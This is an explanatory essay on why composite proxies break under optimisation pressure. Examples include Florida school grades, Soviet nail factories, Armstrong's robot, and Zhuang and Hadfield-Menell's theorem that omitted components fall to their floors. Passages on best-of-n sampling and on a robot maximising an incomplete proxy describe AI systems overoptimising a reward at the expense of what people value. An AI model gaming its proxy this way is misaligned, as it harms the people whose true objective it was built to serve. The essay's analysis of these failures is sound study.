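# Why proxies break when an objective has several components that can be optimised separately

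## Proxies, components and optimisation pressure

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of something they want but cannot easily measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the familiar examples of measuring test scores when people care about education, and gross domestic product when they care about welfare. Many proxies add up scores for several different things. Under strong optimisation, these composite proxies tend to fail by driving a few scores to extremes while the rest drop, even when the people who chose the proxy wanted a balance of all of them.

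Florida's school grades are an example of a composite proxy. The Florida Department of Education's *2025-26 Guide to Calculating School Grades* (2026) lists up to twelve components for a school. They include the share of pupils who pass state tests in English, mathematics, science and social studies, the share who improved on the previous year, and the graduation rate. Each component is worth up to 100 points. The department adds up the points, divides by the number available and converts the percentage into a letter. An elementary school needs 62% for an A. Parents want the school to provide a good education, which depends on the tested subjects but also on music, friendships and much else that the components leave out.

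The good education is the true objective, which is what the designer wants, written as a function of several components. The percentage is the proxy. A component (other authors write "attribute" or "feature") is any quantity that the true objective or the proxy depends on. Music in Florida is an omitted component because the true objective depends on it but the proxy does not.

In symbols, the true objective is U(x₁, …, xₙ), where xᵢ is the level of component i. The proxy is a weighted sum of component scores:

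P = w₁s₁(x₁) + w₂s₂(x₂) + … + wₖsₖ(xₖ), with k ≤ n

Here sᵢ converts the level of component i into a score, and wᵢ is the weight on that score. The sum is separable because each term depends on only one component, so a school can raise one term without considering the others. U need not be separable, and usually nobody can write it down. The components share a budget of teaching hours, money or attention, written c(x₁, …, xₙ) ≤ B, where the cost c rises with every component. Each component has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The set-up follows *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which allows the proxy to be any continuous function that rises with each component it measures. A sum with positive weights and rising, continuous scores is a special case.

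Optimisation pressure is how hard and how long a process searches for higher values of the proxy. The process need not involve anyone with a plan: *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) counts any feedback that promotes a proxy, whether through incentive, reinforcement or selection. Florida's law keeps the pressure up as schools improve by raising the cut-offs for a type of school once more than 75% of schools of that type earn an A or a B, as happened for high schools in 2025-26. In England, the Department for Education's *Key stage 4 performance measures and targeted RISE extension* (2026) proposes new rules for which subjects count towards a school's score. Based on the subjects pupils took in 2023/24, 63% of pupils would fill every slot in the main proposed model, compared with 85% under the current rules. The department expects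 a higher figure in practice because it expects schools to steer pupils towards subjects that fit.

Researchers can measure the optimisation pressure on a language model's answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of optimised answers has moved from the distribution of ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n answers from a model, scores each with the proxy and keeps the one with the highest score. For best-of-n, this divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n. Keeping the best of 64 answers comes to about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and keeping the best of 60,000 to about 10. In tasks such as summarisation, with models of the GPT-3 generation, OpenAI could typically apply about 10 nats by reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall, though this turning point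 will differ for other proxies.

Economists had seen this kind of breakdown much earlier. In the early 1970s central banks began to set policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of those relationships had collapsed, especially for the measures that the banks had picked as targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that year that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observation. The popular wording came from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant,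 2018) distinguishes four variants and defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical link between a goal and its proxy. In the strong case, the true objective falls as the proxy rises. Neither Goodhart's nor Strathern's wording mentions components, and the law applies equally to a proxy that has only one.

### Two senses of "can be optimised separately"

Components can be separate because they share no budget, so each can be raised to its own maximum without taking anything from another. Maximising a weighted sum then raises every measured component to its maximum, whatever the positive weights, and leaves omitted components where they were.

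*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) presents a model in which Goodhart effects occur without a shared budget. A statistician scores people with a linear formula, as a lender might, and people can inflate each input at a cost that depends on that input alone. If costs are quadratic, a person inflates input j by βⱼ/cⱼ, where βⱼ is the input's weight in the formula and cⱼ sets how steeply the cost of faking it rises. People manipulate inputs with larger weights more, but they inflate every input with a positive weight and don't have to lower one to raise another. A statistician who ignores the manipulation predicts too high a value for everyone, so the proxy loses accuracy even though no component has been neglected in favour of another.

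The other sense is that people can change the components one at a time, but every change draws on the same budget. Composite proxies fail only in this second case. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, describes it in the discussion under *When Goodharting is optimal*, where an agent can raise either of two rewards roughly "independently of each other, from a fixed budget". A school can add an hour of reading without changing the content of its science lessons, but it can't also use that hour for science. This hardly matters while the school has spare hours. Once they run out, it has to choose between subjects, and a separable proxy does not reward balance. In Florida's sum, a ten-point gain in mathematics exactly offsets a ten-point loss in science, however low the science score already is.

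Real components often lie in between. Armstrong notes that raising one reward may make another easier to raise, or may raise it directly, as when a pupil who reads better also does better in history. Raising one can also make the other harder to raise, or lower it.

Which case applies can depend on how someone raises the proxy. In *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, uses the old story of Soviet nail factories. Planners judged the factories by the number of nails they made, but the value of the output depended on number, size and strength. In Wentworth's simplified model, a manager who adds machines gets more nails without changing their size or strength, so the count is a good guide to how many machines to order. The manager can also get more nails by shrinking the mould, but the count is then misleading because each nail is smaller. The model leaves out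 the cost of machines. If the factory bought machines and better steel from the same budget, adding machines would also involve a trade-off.

### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of achievable outcomes in which nobody can raise one component without lowering another. Suppose a graph shows a school's reading on the horizontal axis and its music on the vertical axis. The outcomes the school can achieve fill a quarter of a disc, with the square corner at zero, and the curved edge is the frontier. From a point inside the edge, the school can improve either subject or both, but once it reaches the edge, it can improve one only by making the other worse.

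A commenter on *Constructing Goodhart* gave numbers for such a picture, in which the edge is x² + y² = 2 and the true objective is x + y. The best outcome is x = y = 1, with a value of 2. If music (y) is hard to measure and the school maximises x alone, it ends up at x = √2 and y = 0, with a value of about 1.41.

A reply added that the interior of the disc also matters, because it explains why the proxy looked good at first. Suppose the school starts at x = y = 0.5, with a value of 1. As it raises reading and leaves music unchanged, the proxy and the true objective rise together until the value reaches about 1.82 at the edge. After that, it can raise reading only by moving along the edge and giving up music. Reading rises by less than 0.1, music falls from 0.5 to 0, and the value drops to 1.41. That is still higher than where this school began, but a school that started from the best outcome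 would only have lost value.

Wentworth expects most real organisations to start on or near the frontier, because everyone agrees to changes that improve one performance indicator and harm none. Those changes happen early, leaving only contentious ones. From the frontier, improving any single indicator must harm another, although the true objective may still improve for a while. For instance, a needlessly perfectionist factory would do well to make more nails. Wentworth offers no data on where organisations start, and one that had not yet made the uncontroversial changes could optimise its proxy further before doing so became harmful.

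The shape of the frontier also affects how much harm an error in the proxy does. Armstrong points out that when the frontier is well rounded, a middling outcome gives every component something and small errors do little harm, but when it is flat, a small error can move the outcome all the way to one end.

### Three ways in which a proxy can differ from the true objective

A proxy can omit some components of the objective. Neth calls this a subset proxy and attributes it to the limits of measurement, because designers score what they can count. Florida's grade omits music for much the same reason, and the nail count omits size and strength.

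A proxy can also include the right components and weight them wrongly. In Neth's example, the true objective is αx + βy, but nobody knows the weights, so people use the sum x + y. Florida gives each of its twelve components 100 points, but four concern English and only one concerns science, so English carries four times the weight of science. In England the weighting is explicit. The Department for Education's *Secondary accountability measures* (2025) counts mathematics twice in a pupil's score, and English twice if the pupil sits both language and literature. Whether any of these weights is wrong depends on what the public wants from its schools.

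Finally, a proxy can have the wrong shape. Most things that people value have diminishing returns, so each further unit adds less value than the one before, but a typical proxy adds up raw scores and counts every unit equally. Armstrong's example is a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun, which a linear sum could rate as highly as one that has both. This mistake is easy to make in good faith. Manheim and Garrabrant observe that a simple formula can fit well over the observed range and fail outside it, because the terms it leaves out are small within that range. A district that has only ever seen middling scores has little way of telling whether value keeps rising in a straight line or flattens near the top.

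Mateusz's *Goodhart typology via structure, function, and randomness* classifies these errors slightly differently. Missing variables are errors of structure, while wrong weights and wrong shapes are errors of function. The third category, misjudged randomness, can spoil a proxy with a single component just as easily.

A small calculation shows the three differences together. Suppose a school has 100 hours to divide among reading (x₁), mathematics (x₂) and music (x₃), and each hour raises its subject by one point. Suppose also that the true objective is U = √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, where the square roots give each subject diminishing returns.

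| What the school maximises | Reading | Mathematics | Music | True value U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true objective | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 17.3 |
| Music omitted: √x₁ + √x₂ | 50 | 50 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Reading weighted double: 2√x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃ | 66.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| Wrong shape: x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

The proxy in the last row is a plain sum, so every division of the 100 hours scores the same and the proxy alone does not determine the outcome. If reading is even slightly easier to raise than the other two subjects, the highest score comes from giving it all the hours, which economists call a corner solution. The sizes of the losses depend on the numbers chosen here, and a large enough error in the weights would cause as much loss as an omission. But this proxy does worst in the table even though it includes every subject and weights them all equally, because it gives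 the hundredth hour of reading as many points as the first hour of music.

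## When maximising a sum favours a few components

If each unit of component i uses cᵢ of the budget, one more unit of budget for that component adds wᵢsᵢ′(xᵢ)/cᵢ to the proxy's weighted sum, where sᵢ′(xᵢ) is the slope of the component's score at its current level. This is the component's marginal return per unit of budget. Moving a little budget from a component with a lower marginal return to one with a higher return raises the sum, so the best division depends on how marginal returns change as a component grows.

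### Linear and increasing returns

When returns are linear, a component's marginal return stays the same however much of the budget it receives. Maximising the sum therefore means giving the whole budget to the component with the highest ratio of weight to resources needed per unit.

Suppose a proxy is the weighted sum of three components, with weights of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90, and there are 10 units of a resource to divide among them. Maximising the proxy puts all 10 units into the first component and scores 10, while an even split scores 9.5. If the true objective is √x₁ + √x₂ + √x₃, where each x is the amount a component receives, the even split is the best possible division. Its true value is 5.48, compared with 3.16 when the first component receives everything. Relative to the even split, maximising the proxy therefore raises the proxy score by about 5% and lowers the true value by 42%.

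A small change in the weights can move the whole budget from one component to another. If the designer raises the second weight from 0.95 to 0.99, the allocation stays the same. At 1.01, all ten units go to the second component. In *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization*, Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) analyse a case with two objectives and a straight Pareto frontier. The weighted sum selects one end of the frontier when the first weight is above one half and the other end when it is below. At exactly one half, every point on the frontier ties. They also show that the jump disappears if the formula is curved. For example, if the designer squares each objective's shortfall before adding, weights of 0.51 and 0.49 lead to a division of 51 to 49.

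Repeating a choice many times does not by itself balance the components. *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits* (2026) considers agents that repeatedly choose among actions and receive several rewards each time. If the weights on the rewards are fixed and there are no other constraints, such an agent never needs to mix actions to maximise its expected score, because the expected score of a mixture is an average of its actions' expected scores and cannot exceed the highest of them.

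With increasing returns, where each further unit adds more than the one before, the best score comes from putting the whole budget into one component (a corner solution), even when the weights are equal. If two components score x₁² and x₂² and the budget is 10, an even split scores 50 and putting everything into either component scores 100. A maximiser that works in small steps may also end up in the wrong corner. Suppose the second term has a weight of 1.2 and the maximiser starts with 6 units in the first component and 4 in the second. The marginal return is 12 for the first and 9.6 for the second, so the maximiser moves budget to the first until it has all 10 units. The final score is 100, but the other corner would have scored 120.

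In such a case, no choice of weights makes an even split maximise the sum. An even split gives each component a score of 25, while the extremes give 100 to one and 0 to the other. If the two weights add up to 1, the even split scores 25 and the better extreme scores at least 50. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) states more generally that no weighted sum can find outcomes on the parts of a Pareto frontier that bend inwards.

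### Diminishing returns

With diminishing returns, a component becomes a worse buy as it grows. The maximiser funds the best buy until its marginal return has fallen to that of the next best, and then funds both. At the optimum, every funded component has the same marginal return per unit of cost:

w₁s₁′(x₁)/c₁ = w₂s₂′(x₂)/c₂ = … = λ

Here λ is the amount that one more unit of budget would add to the sum.

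Suppose the designer keeps the weights of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 but scores each component by its square root. The slope of w√x is w/(2√x). If a unit of each component uses the same amount of the budget, the slopes are equal at the best division, so each component's share is proportional to the square of its weight. (This is why the school that counted reading double gave it four times as many hours as mathematics.) A budget of 10 divides into 3.69, 3.33 and 2.99. If the true objective weights the three square roots equally, the errors in the weights reduce the true value by about 0.1%. Raising the second weight to 1.01 increases that component's share from 3.33 to 3.60, whereas under the linear sum it would move all ten units to that component.

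The square root also has an infinite slope at zero, so it is always worth giving at least a little of the budget to every component with a positive weight.

Needing more resources for each further unit of a component has the same effect as diminishing returns. In an example of Neth's, a world can have x units of happiness and y units of beauty as long as 2ˣ + 2ʸ is no more than 20, so each further unit uses up twice as much of the 20 as the last. The sum x + y is then highest at about 3.32 units of each. A linear proxy leads to a corner only if resource use is also linear, or close enough to it.

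### Diminishing returns with a finite slope at zero

Some components have diminishing returns but are worth only a limited amount even at the start. The term w·log(1 + x) has a slope of w/(1 + x), which is w when x is zero. If its weight is 0.3, a unit of budget can never add more than 0.3, and the maximiser ignores it while a better buy remains. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.3 and unit costs, the best division depends on the size of the budget:

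| Budget | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 56.2 | 27.6 | 16.2 |

Spending a budget of 1 on the first component lowers its slope from 1 to 0.5, the second component's starting slope. The two then share each addition to the budget. When the budget reaches 3, both slopes have fallen to 0.3 and the third component becomes worth funding. With very large budgets, the shares approach the ratio of the weights, about 56%, 28% and 17%.

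In general, all funded components have the same marginal return, λ, and a component gets nothing if its marginal return at zero funding is no higher than λ. This rule follows from the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for an optimum under constraints. According to TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, William Karush derived the conditions in a 1939 master's thesis, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker found them independently in 1951.

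Engineers use the rule to divide a transmitter's power among communication channels. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues give the rate of channel i as log(αᵢ + xᵢ), where xᵢ is the channel's power. The best division resembles water poured over an uneven floor whose height at channel i is αᵢ. The water settles at one level, so the channels with the lowest floor get the most power and those whose floor is above the water get none. With more total power, more channels get a share.

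A larger budget can therefore restore balance between the components, but optimising harder with the same budget cannot. With a budget of 1, a more thorough search only makes it more certain that the first component gets everything. If returns are linear, the second component gets nothing, however large the budget.

### Armstrong's robot

The weights in a sum can also be probabilities. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong imagines a robot on a row of squares that can move one square left or right each turn, or stay put. One possible reward gives 1 for every turn on the left-hand square, and another gives 1 for every turn on the right-hand square. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first reward being correct and 49.9% to the second, and it can't learn more. A turn on the left is worth 0.501 in expectation and a turn on the right 0.499, so the robot goes left and stays there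 forever.

Armstrong argues that this policy is optimal even for someone who cares only about the right-hand reward, though it seems wrong for such a small difference to make that reward irrelevant. Suppose this person has to choose the robot's policy before learning which reward the robot will consider more probable, and that either is equally likely. If the robot commits to the more probable reward, there is an even chance that it will spend every turn on the person's reward. If it moves back and forth, it wastes turns in the middle and the person gets less on average. The person would object to the first policy only after learning that the robot had given their reward a probability of 49.9%.

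The argument holds only if both rewards are equally likely to come out ahead. Armstrong expects this condition to fail in many real cases, because learning processes tend to favour simple rewards and what people want is complicated. The true objective would then usually be the less probable candidate, and might not be among the candidates at all. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that the argument also depends on the robot being unable to gather more information. If it can, committing to its current best guess is almost always a mistake, and Armstrong agreed.

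Armstrong's second version adds slight diminishing returns, so a robot that has already spent n turns on a square earns 1/(log n + 1) for the next turn there instead of 1. The robot also discounts future turns, because otherwise it would have no best policy. The optimal policy now returns to both squares infinitely often, provided neither reward has a probability of zero. With probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9%, the robot has reason to move after two turns on the left, because a third turn there is worth about 0.30 (using natural logarithms) and a first turn on the right is worth about 0.50.

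But "infinitely often" is a weak guarantee when one reward is much more probable than the other. A robot that is 99% sure of the left-hand reward would need to spend more than 10⁴² turns on the left before a first turn on the right was worth more than another on the left. That first turn has only a limited value, as with log(1 + x), so a robot with a realistic number of turns would never take it.

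A compromise that serves both rewards can also change what the robot chooses, even if returns are linear. Armstrong adds a square that gives 0.7 under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one, and another that gives the reverse. The first is worth about 0.60 per turn, so the robot stays there. It would prefer this square to the original left-hand square until it was more than 62.5% sure of the left-hand reward. Armstrong calls the benefits of such compromises "gains from trade".

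Interactions between the rewards can also make matters worse. If the extra squares pay 1.5 under one reward and −0.1 under the other, the robot chooses the square that is good for the left-hand reward and harms the right-hand one. Armstrong first described this as a negative-sum case. A commenter noticed that the payoffs add to 1.4, more than the compromise's 1.2, and suggested that the problem was instead that the best outcome for one reward was bad for the other. Armstrong accepted the correction and revised the post.

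The same commenter added that a Pareto frontier that bends inwards favours extremes, as a flat one does, and expected most real frontiers to bend inwards in some places and outwards in others. A small change in beliefs could then make the robot jump to a distant point on the frontier, but it would usually stop short of giving everything to one reward.

### When a corner solution harms the true objective

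A corner solution does no harm if the true objective has its optimum in the same corner. A hospital that can buy the same drug from two suppliers has no reason to split its order equally. If the true objective is the sum of log(1 + x) terms in the table above, an organisation with a budget of 1 is right to spend it all on the first component.

When the true objective is linear, putting the whole budget into the wrong component can do little harm. Suppose the true weights are 0.95, 1.00 and 0.90, and the designer has swapped the first two. This small error makes the maximiser put its entire budget of 10 into the first component instead of the second, but lowers the true value only from 10 to 9.5.

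The harm comes when the true objective has diminishing returns that the proxy leaves out. In the square-root example, the tenth unit of the first component adds only 0.16 to the true value, while the first unit of either neglected component would add 1. Moving a single unit would raise the true value from 3.16 to 4. Armstrong thinks most human preferences have diminishing returns, so that if two small changes to the world cancel out, making both a million times larger would typically leave the world much worse. Armstrong's robot loses nothing by going to an extreme because its two rewards really are linear.

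In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) work out how much harm a proxy can do when it includes every component but trades them off wrongly. Their "tradeoff proxies" are continuous functions that rise with each component, so strong enough optimisation always leads to the Pareto frontier. They prove that, when the set of achievable outcomes is bounded, some tradeoff proxy will drive the true value down to a given level or below if and only if a point on the frontier has a true value that low. In the square-root example, the lowest points on the frontier are the three corners, each with a true value of 3.16. The weighted sum therefore does as badly as any tradeoff proxy can.

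Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a restaurant on a fixed ingredients budget and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The frontier between the two is a curve, and one proxy that rises with both is highest where the restaurant gives up satisfaction entirely. They stress that they have shown only that such proxies exist, and they do not estimate how likely training is to produce one.

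Whether people count the result as harm also depends on what they compare it with. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the shortfall from the best achievable outcome, and actual proxy loss as the shortfall from the status quo. Minimal Balance guarantees an ideal loss, and holds if no best outcome leaves all the neglected components at their floors. Actual Balance guarantees an actual loss, and holds if some neglected component is now above its floor and every outcome that puts it at the floor is worse than the status quo. Neth states both conditions for components that the proxy omits, but they apply equally to components that are included in a sum and end up at their floors when it is maximised.

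The square-root example always satisfies Minimal Balance, because its best outcome is an even split. Whether it satisfies Actual Balance depends on the starting point. An organisation that starts with one unit of each component and most of its budget unspent has a true value of 3, so even the corner is a slight improvement. One that starts with three units of each has a true value of 5.20. It could reach at most 4.47 with any component at zero, so it satisfies Actual Balance, and at the corner it loses 39% of its starting value. Higher floors would limit the loss. If no component could fall below 2 units, maximising the same linear proxy would lead to 6, 2 and 2 units, with a true value of 5.28.

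### Selection among random candidates

Some optimisers generate many candidates and keep the one with the highest total, as best-of-n sampling does with a language model's answers. A few components can make up most of the winner's total even if the components don't compete for a shared budget. Whether this happens depends on how common extreme values of each component are.

Suppose a university ranks applicants by the sum of two independent marks, each normally distributed and measured in standard deviations above the average. An applicant can reach a total of 6 with two marks of 3, or with one mark of 6 and one average mark. The first combination is about 8,100 times as likely. Among applicants with a total of 6, each mark is typically within about 0.7 of 3.

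Now suppose an investor ranks companies by their combined sales of two unrelated products. Sales of each product are at least 1 and follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with a probability density proportional to 1/sales³. For a company with total sales of 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 16,000 times as likely as an even split, so one product usually supplies nearly all of the total.

Finding the most likely way for two independent components to reach a given total is mathematically the same as dividing a budget, with the total as the budget and the log density as the score. The density of a pair is the product of the components' densities, so its logarithm is a sum. The most likely split therefore maximises log f(x₁) + log f(x₂), where f is the density of each component and x₁ + x₂ is fixed. For a normal distribution, the log density curves downwards, like diminishing returns, and the most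 likely split is even. For a power law, it curves upwards, like increasing returns, and the most likely split puts nearly all of the total in one component. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa show the same contrast with contour plots and find that the change occurs when the density falls like e⁻ˣ.

Lehtomaa (2015), in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*, proves how two independent, non-negative components with the same distribution split their total as it grows. If the log density eventually curves downwards, then under a further condition each component's share approaches one half. If it eventually curves upwards, then under the same condition one component makes up nearly all of the total, and each is equally likely to be that one. For the exponential distribution, which lies on the boundary between these cases, every split is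 equally likely however large the total.

Heavy tails are therefore a good but inexact guide to whether one component will dominate. A variable X is usually called heavy-tailed if the average of eˢˣ is infinite for every positive s. Lehtomaa gives a light-tailed distribution, with density proportional to e^(−x−√x), for which one component still dominates large totals. Another distribution, with density proportional to e^(−x+√x), has more probability in its tail but splits large totals evenly.

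The pattern extends to more than two components. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) describes a "catastrophe principle" for heavy-tailed distributions such as the power law and the lognormal, in which a large sum is due to one large term. Under the "conspiracy principle", which covers the normal and exponential distributions, a large sum usually comes from many above-average terms. These terms need not be equal, as the exponential case shows.

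If one component has a heavier tail than the other, it may account for nearly all of any large total. Thomas and Kwa give an example with two heavy-tailed terms in which selecting equally hard on each term raises one only half as much as the other. As the total grows, the expected value of the weaker term returns to what it would have been without selection. They are mainly interested in the case where the stronger term is measurement error, but the calculation is the same when both terms are components that people value.

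Real components often have limits that the mathematics leaves out. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) notes that in physical spreading processes, a finite speed of travel cuts off the far tail, and the simple form of the principle no longer holds. A cap on a component's score has a similar effect, because once that component reaches the cap, any further increase in the total has to come from the others.

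Unlike a corner solution under a budget, selection of this kind does not push the other components to their floors. In the heavy-tailed case, they stay close to their ordinary levels. The winner can still be a poor choice if the true objective has diminishing returns. If the true objective is √x₁ + √x₂, a company with sales of 99 and 1 has a true value of 10.9. A company with sales of 40 and 40 has a true value of 12.6 but ranks lower because its total is 80 rather than 100.

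These results describe best-of-n sampling better than they describe training, because training changes the model that produces the candidates. They also assume that the components are independent. If candidates that are good on one component tend to be good on the others, the candidate with the highest total will more often be good on all of them.

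## What happens to components the proxy omits or underweights

Diminishing returns can stop an optimiser from cutting a component to its minimum, but only if the component counts towards the proxy. An omitted component has a weight of zero, so putting resources into it adds nothing to the proxy, however little of it is left and however much people value it.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model a person who cares about L components of the world and relies on a robot to change them. The person gives the robot a proxy that depends on only J of these components (J < L) and never updates it. The true objective, the proxy and the cost are continuous, and each rises with every component it depends on.

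The robot changes the world gradually, staying within the budget and above the floors, and the proxy either reaches its highest achievable value or keeps approaching it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot optimises, so their results hold for any optimisation method that meets these conditions.

### Why omitted components end at their floors

Their Theorem 1 is that if the robot settles on a single state, every omitted component is at its floor in that state. To prove it, suppose the opposite and look for a contradiction:

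1. The robot settles on a state x* in which some omitted component k is above its floor. Since the robot has finished optimising, no achievable state has a higher proxy score than x*.
2. Lower k slightly, keeping it above its floor. The proxy does not depend on k, so the score stays the same. The cost falls, because it rises and falls with every component.
3. There is now some unspent budget. Because the cost is continuous, a small enough increase in a measured component j will fit within it.
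4. The proxy rises with j, so the new state has a higher score than x*. This contradicts step 1, so no omitted component can be above its floor.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell had described the idea informally in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), warning that an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Under the theorem's conditions, the omitted components always reach a specific extreme, their minimum values.

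The true objective does not appear in the proof, so the omitted components end at their floors however much or little people value them. Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that shares no components with the true objective. Suppose people care only about x but measure y because the two have tended to rise together. Maximising y pushes x to its floor, and the correlation that made y look like a good proxy disappears.

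The proof depends heavily on its assumptions about the cost. A referee who reviewed Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, complained that the assumptions about strictly increasing functions "are doing a lot of work" without much discussion. Step 2 works only if cutting the omitted component frees some budget. Suppose a school's proxy omits pupils' sleep, but tired pupils need more teaching to reach the same test scores. Cutting sleep would then use up teaching hours instead of freeing them, so a school that maximised test scores would protect sleep up to the point where more of it no longer helped. The argument also doesn't apply to an omitted component that uses none of the budget, because the robot gains nothing by cutting it.

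### A recommendation system with four components

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true objective is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the page has limited space, so the squares of the four components can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely difficult. The designers use revenue plus engagement quality as their proxy.

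If all the floors are at zero, the best outcome sets each component to 5 and is worth 20. Maximising the proxy instead sets revenue and engagement quality to about 7.07 each and the other two components to zero, so the outcome is worth only 14.1.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's account, the site begins with a chronological or random ranking, which gives it high diversity and well-being. Suppose those two components start at 6 and the two measured ones at 2. The site then uses 80 of its budget of 100. If the measured components rise together and the omitted ones fall together, the values change as follows:

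| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare budget runs out | 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.5 |
| Best outcome | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Past the best outcome | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| Near the end | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide until it reaches 10. For a while after that the true value hardly changes, and then it falls faster and faster. The last 1% increase in the proxy, from 14 to 14.14, lowers the true value by nearly 2. When diversity is already low, cutting it from 1 to 0 frees only one unit of the budget of 100, so the site has to give up a lot of diversity for a tiny increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's plot also rises, levels off and then falls rapidly.

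Rising costs keep revenue and engagement quality equal throughout but don't improve the omitted components. Because the four components are interchangeable in this example, a proxy made from any other pair gives the same true value. With J measured components, the true value is 10√J, which is 10 for one component, 14.1 for two, 17.3 for three and 20 for all four.

The example needs floors at zero or above, because a sum of squares rises with a component only when that component is positive. If diversity could be negative, the robot would still stop at zero, since negative values also use up the budget. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say the example meets the conditions of their Theorem 2, on unlimited losses. But with this sum-of-squares constraint, lowering the floors below zero would leave the outcome at 14.1.

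### When losses can grow without limit

Theorem 1 does not establish whether the outcome is bad. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, leaving the omitted components at their floors may even be the best choice. Theorem 2 shows when the outcome must be bad, using a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Compactness holds if, for every level of true value u, the states that are within the budget and worth at least u form a closed and bounded set when the floors are ignored. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually reach states that are outside the budget or worth less than u.

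The theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if maximising any proxy that omits a component can make the true value arbitrarily low. More precisely, for any such proxy, any component it omits and any level u, maximising the proxy brings the true value down to u or below if that component's floor is low enough.

One direction of the proof reuses the trade from Theorem 1. Compactness ensures that some state has the highest proxy score among those worth at least u. If the floor is low enough, the robot can start from that state, cut the omitted component slightly and raise a measured one, which gives a higher score than any state worth at least u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must then eventually end up in states worth less than u.

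In Neth's world of happiness (x) and beauty (y), where 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20, the harm from leaving beauty out of the proxy depends on how low beauty can fall. Suppose the true objective is x + y and the proxy is happiness alone. If beauty can't fall below 0, the robot reaches 4.25 units of happiness and 0 of beauty, for a true value of 4.25. If beauty can fall to −1, the true value is 3.29, and if it can fall to −10, the true value is −5.68. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, so lowering beauty's minimum from 0 to −10 raises the proxy by less than 0.1 but reduces the true value by almost 10.

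Compactness fails if people would keep making the same trade indefinitely. In another of Neth's examples, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true objective is x + 2y and the proxy is y. Each unit moved from x to y raises the true value by 1, however low x already is, so maximising the proxy also maximises the true objective wherever the floors are.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a simpler test that is enough to guarantee Compactness. They define a component's sensitivity as the true value of a little more of it divided by the extra cost. Compactness holds if three conditions are met:

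- The true objective and the cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each component.
- Each component's sensitivity never rises as the component grows, and eventually approaches zero.
- The cost of a further unit of any component never falls below some fixed positive amount.

Diminishing returns or rising costs can each make sensitivity fall. The same features that make a balanced outcome valuable can therefore make omitting a component dangerous.

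Theorem 2 covers every proxy that leaves something out, so a designer whose objective satisfies Compactness can't escape the result by choosing more carefully which components to measure. The NeurIPS referee thought the theorem came close to restating its own condition, since it amounts to saying that utility can fall without limit unless it is possible to move arbitrarily far without that happening. This is fair as a description of the mathematics.

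### Neth's objections to Compactness

Neth argues that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another.

Compactness is too weak a condition because it guarantees harm only if some floor is low enough, and actual floors may not be. Suppose the world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total value of 4, and both floors are at zero. A robot that maximises only happiness ends with a total value of 4.25, slightly more than at the start. Compactness holds, but the floor on beauty stops the robot before it does more harm than good. If beauty could fall below about −0.26, the final value would be below 4.

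Compactness doesn't even ensure that the proxy misses the best outcome. Neth changes the budget to 2ˣ⁺³ + 2ʸ ≤ 20 and the true objective to x + 2y. The proxy omits x, and neither component can fall below zero. The first unit of x now uses 8 of the 20, although people value x only half as much as y. The best outcome has no x and about 3.58 units of y, and maximising y alone reaches it.

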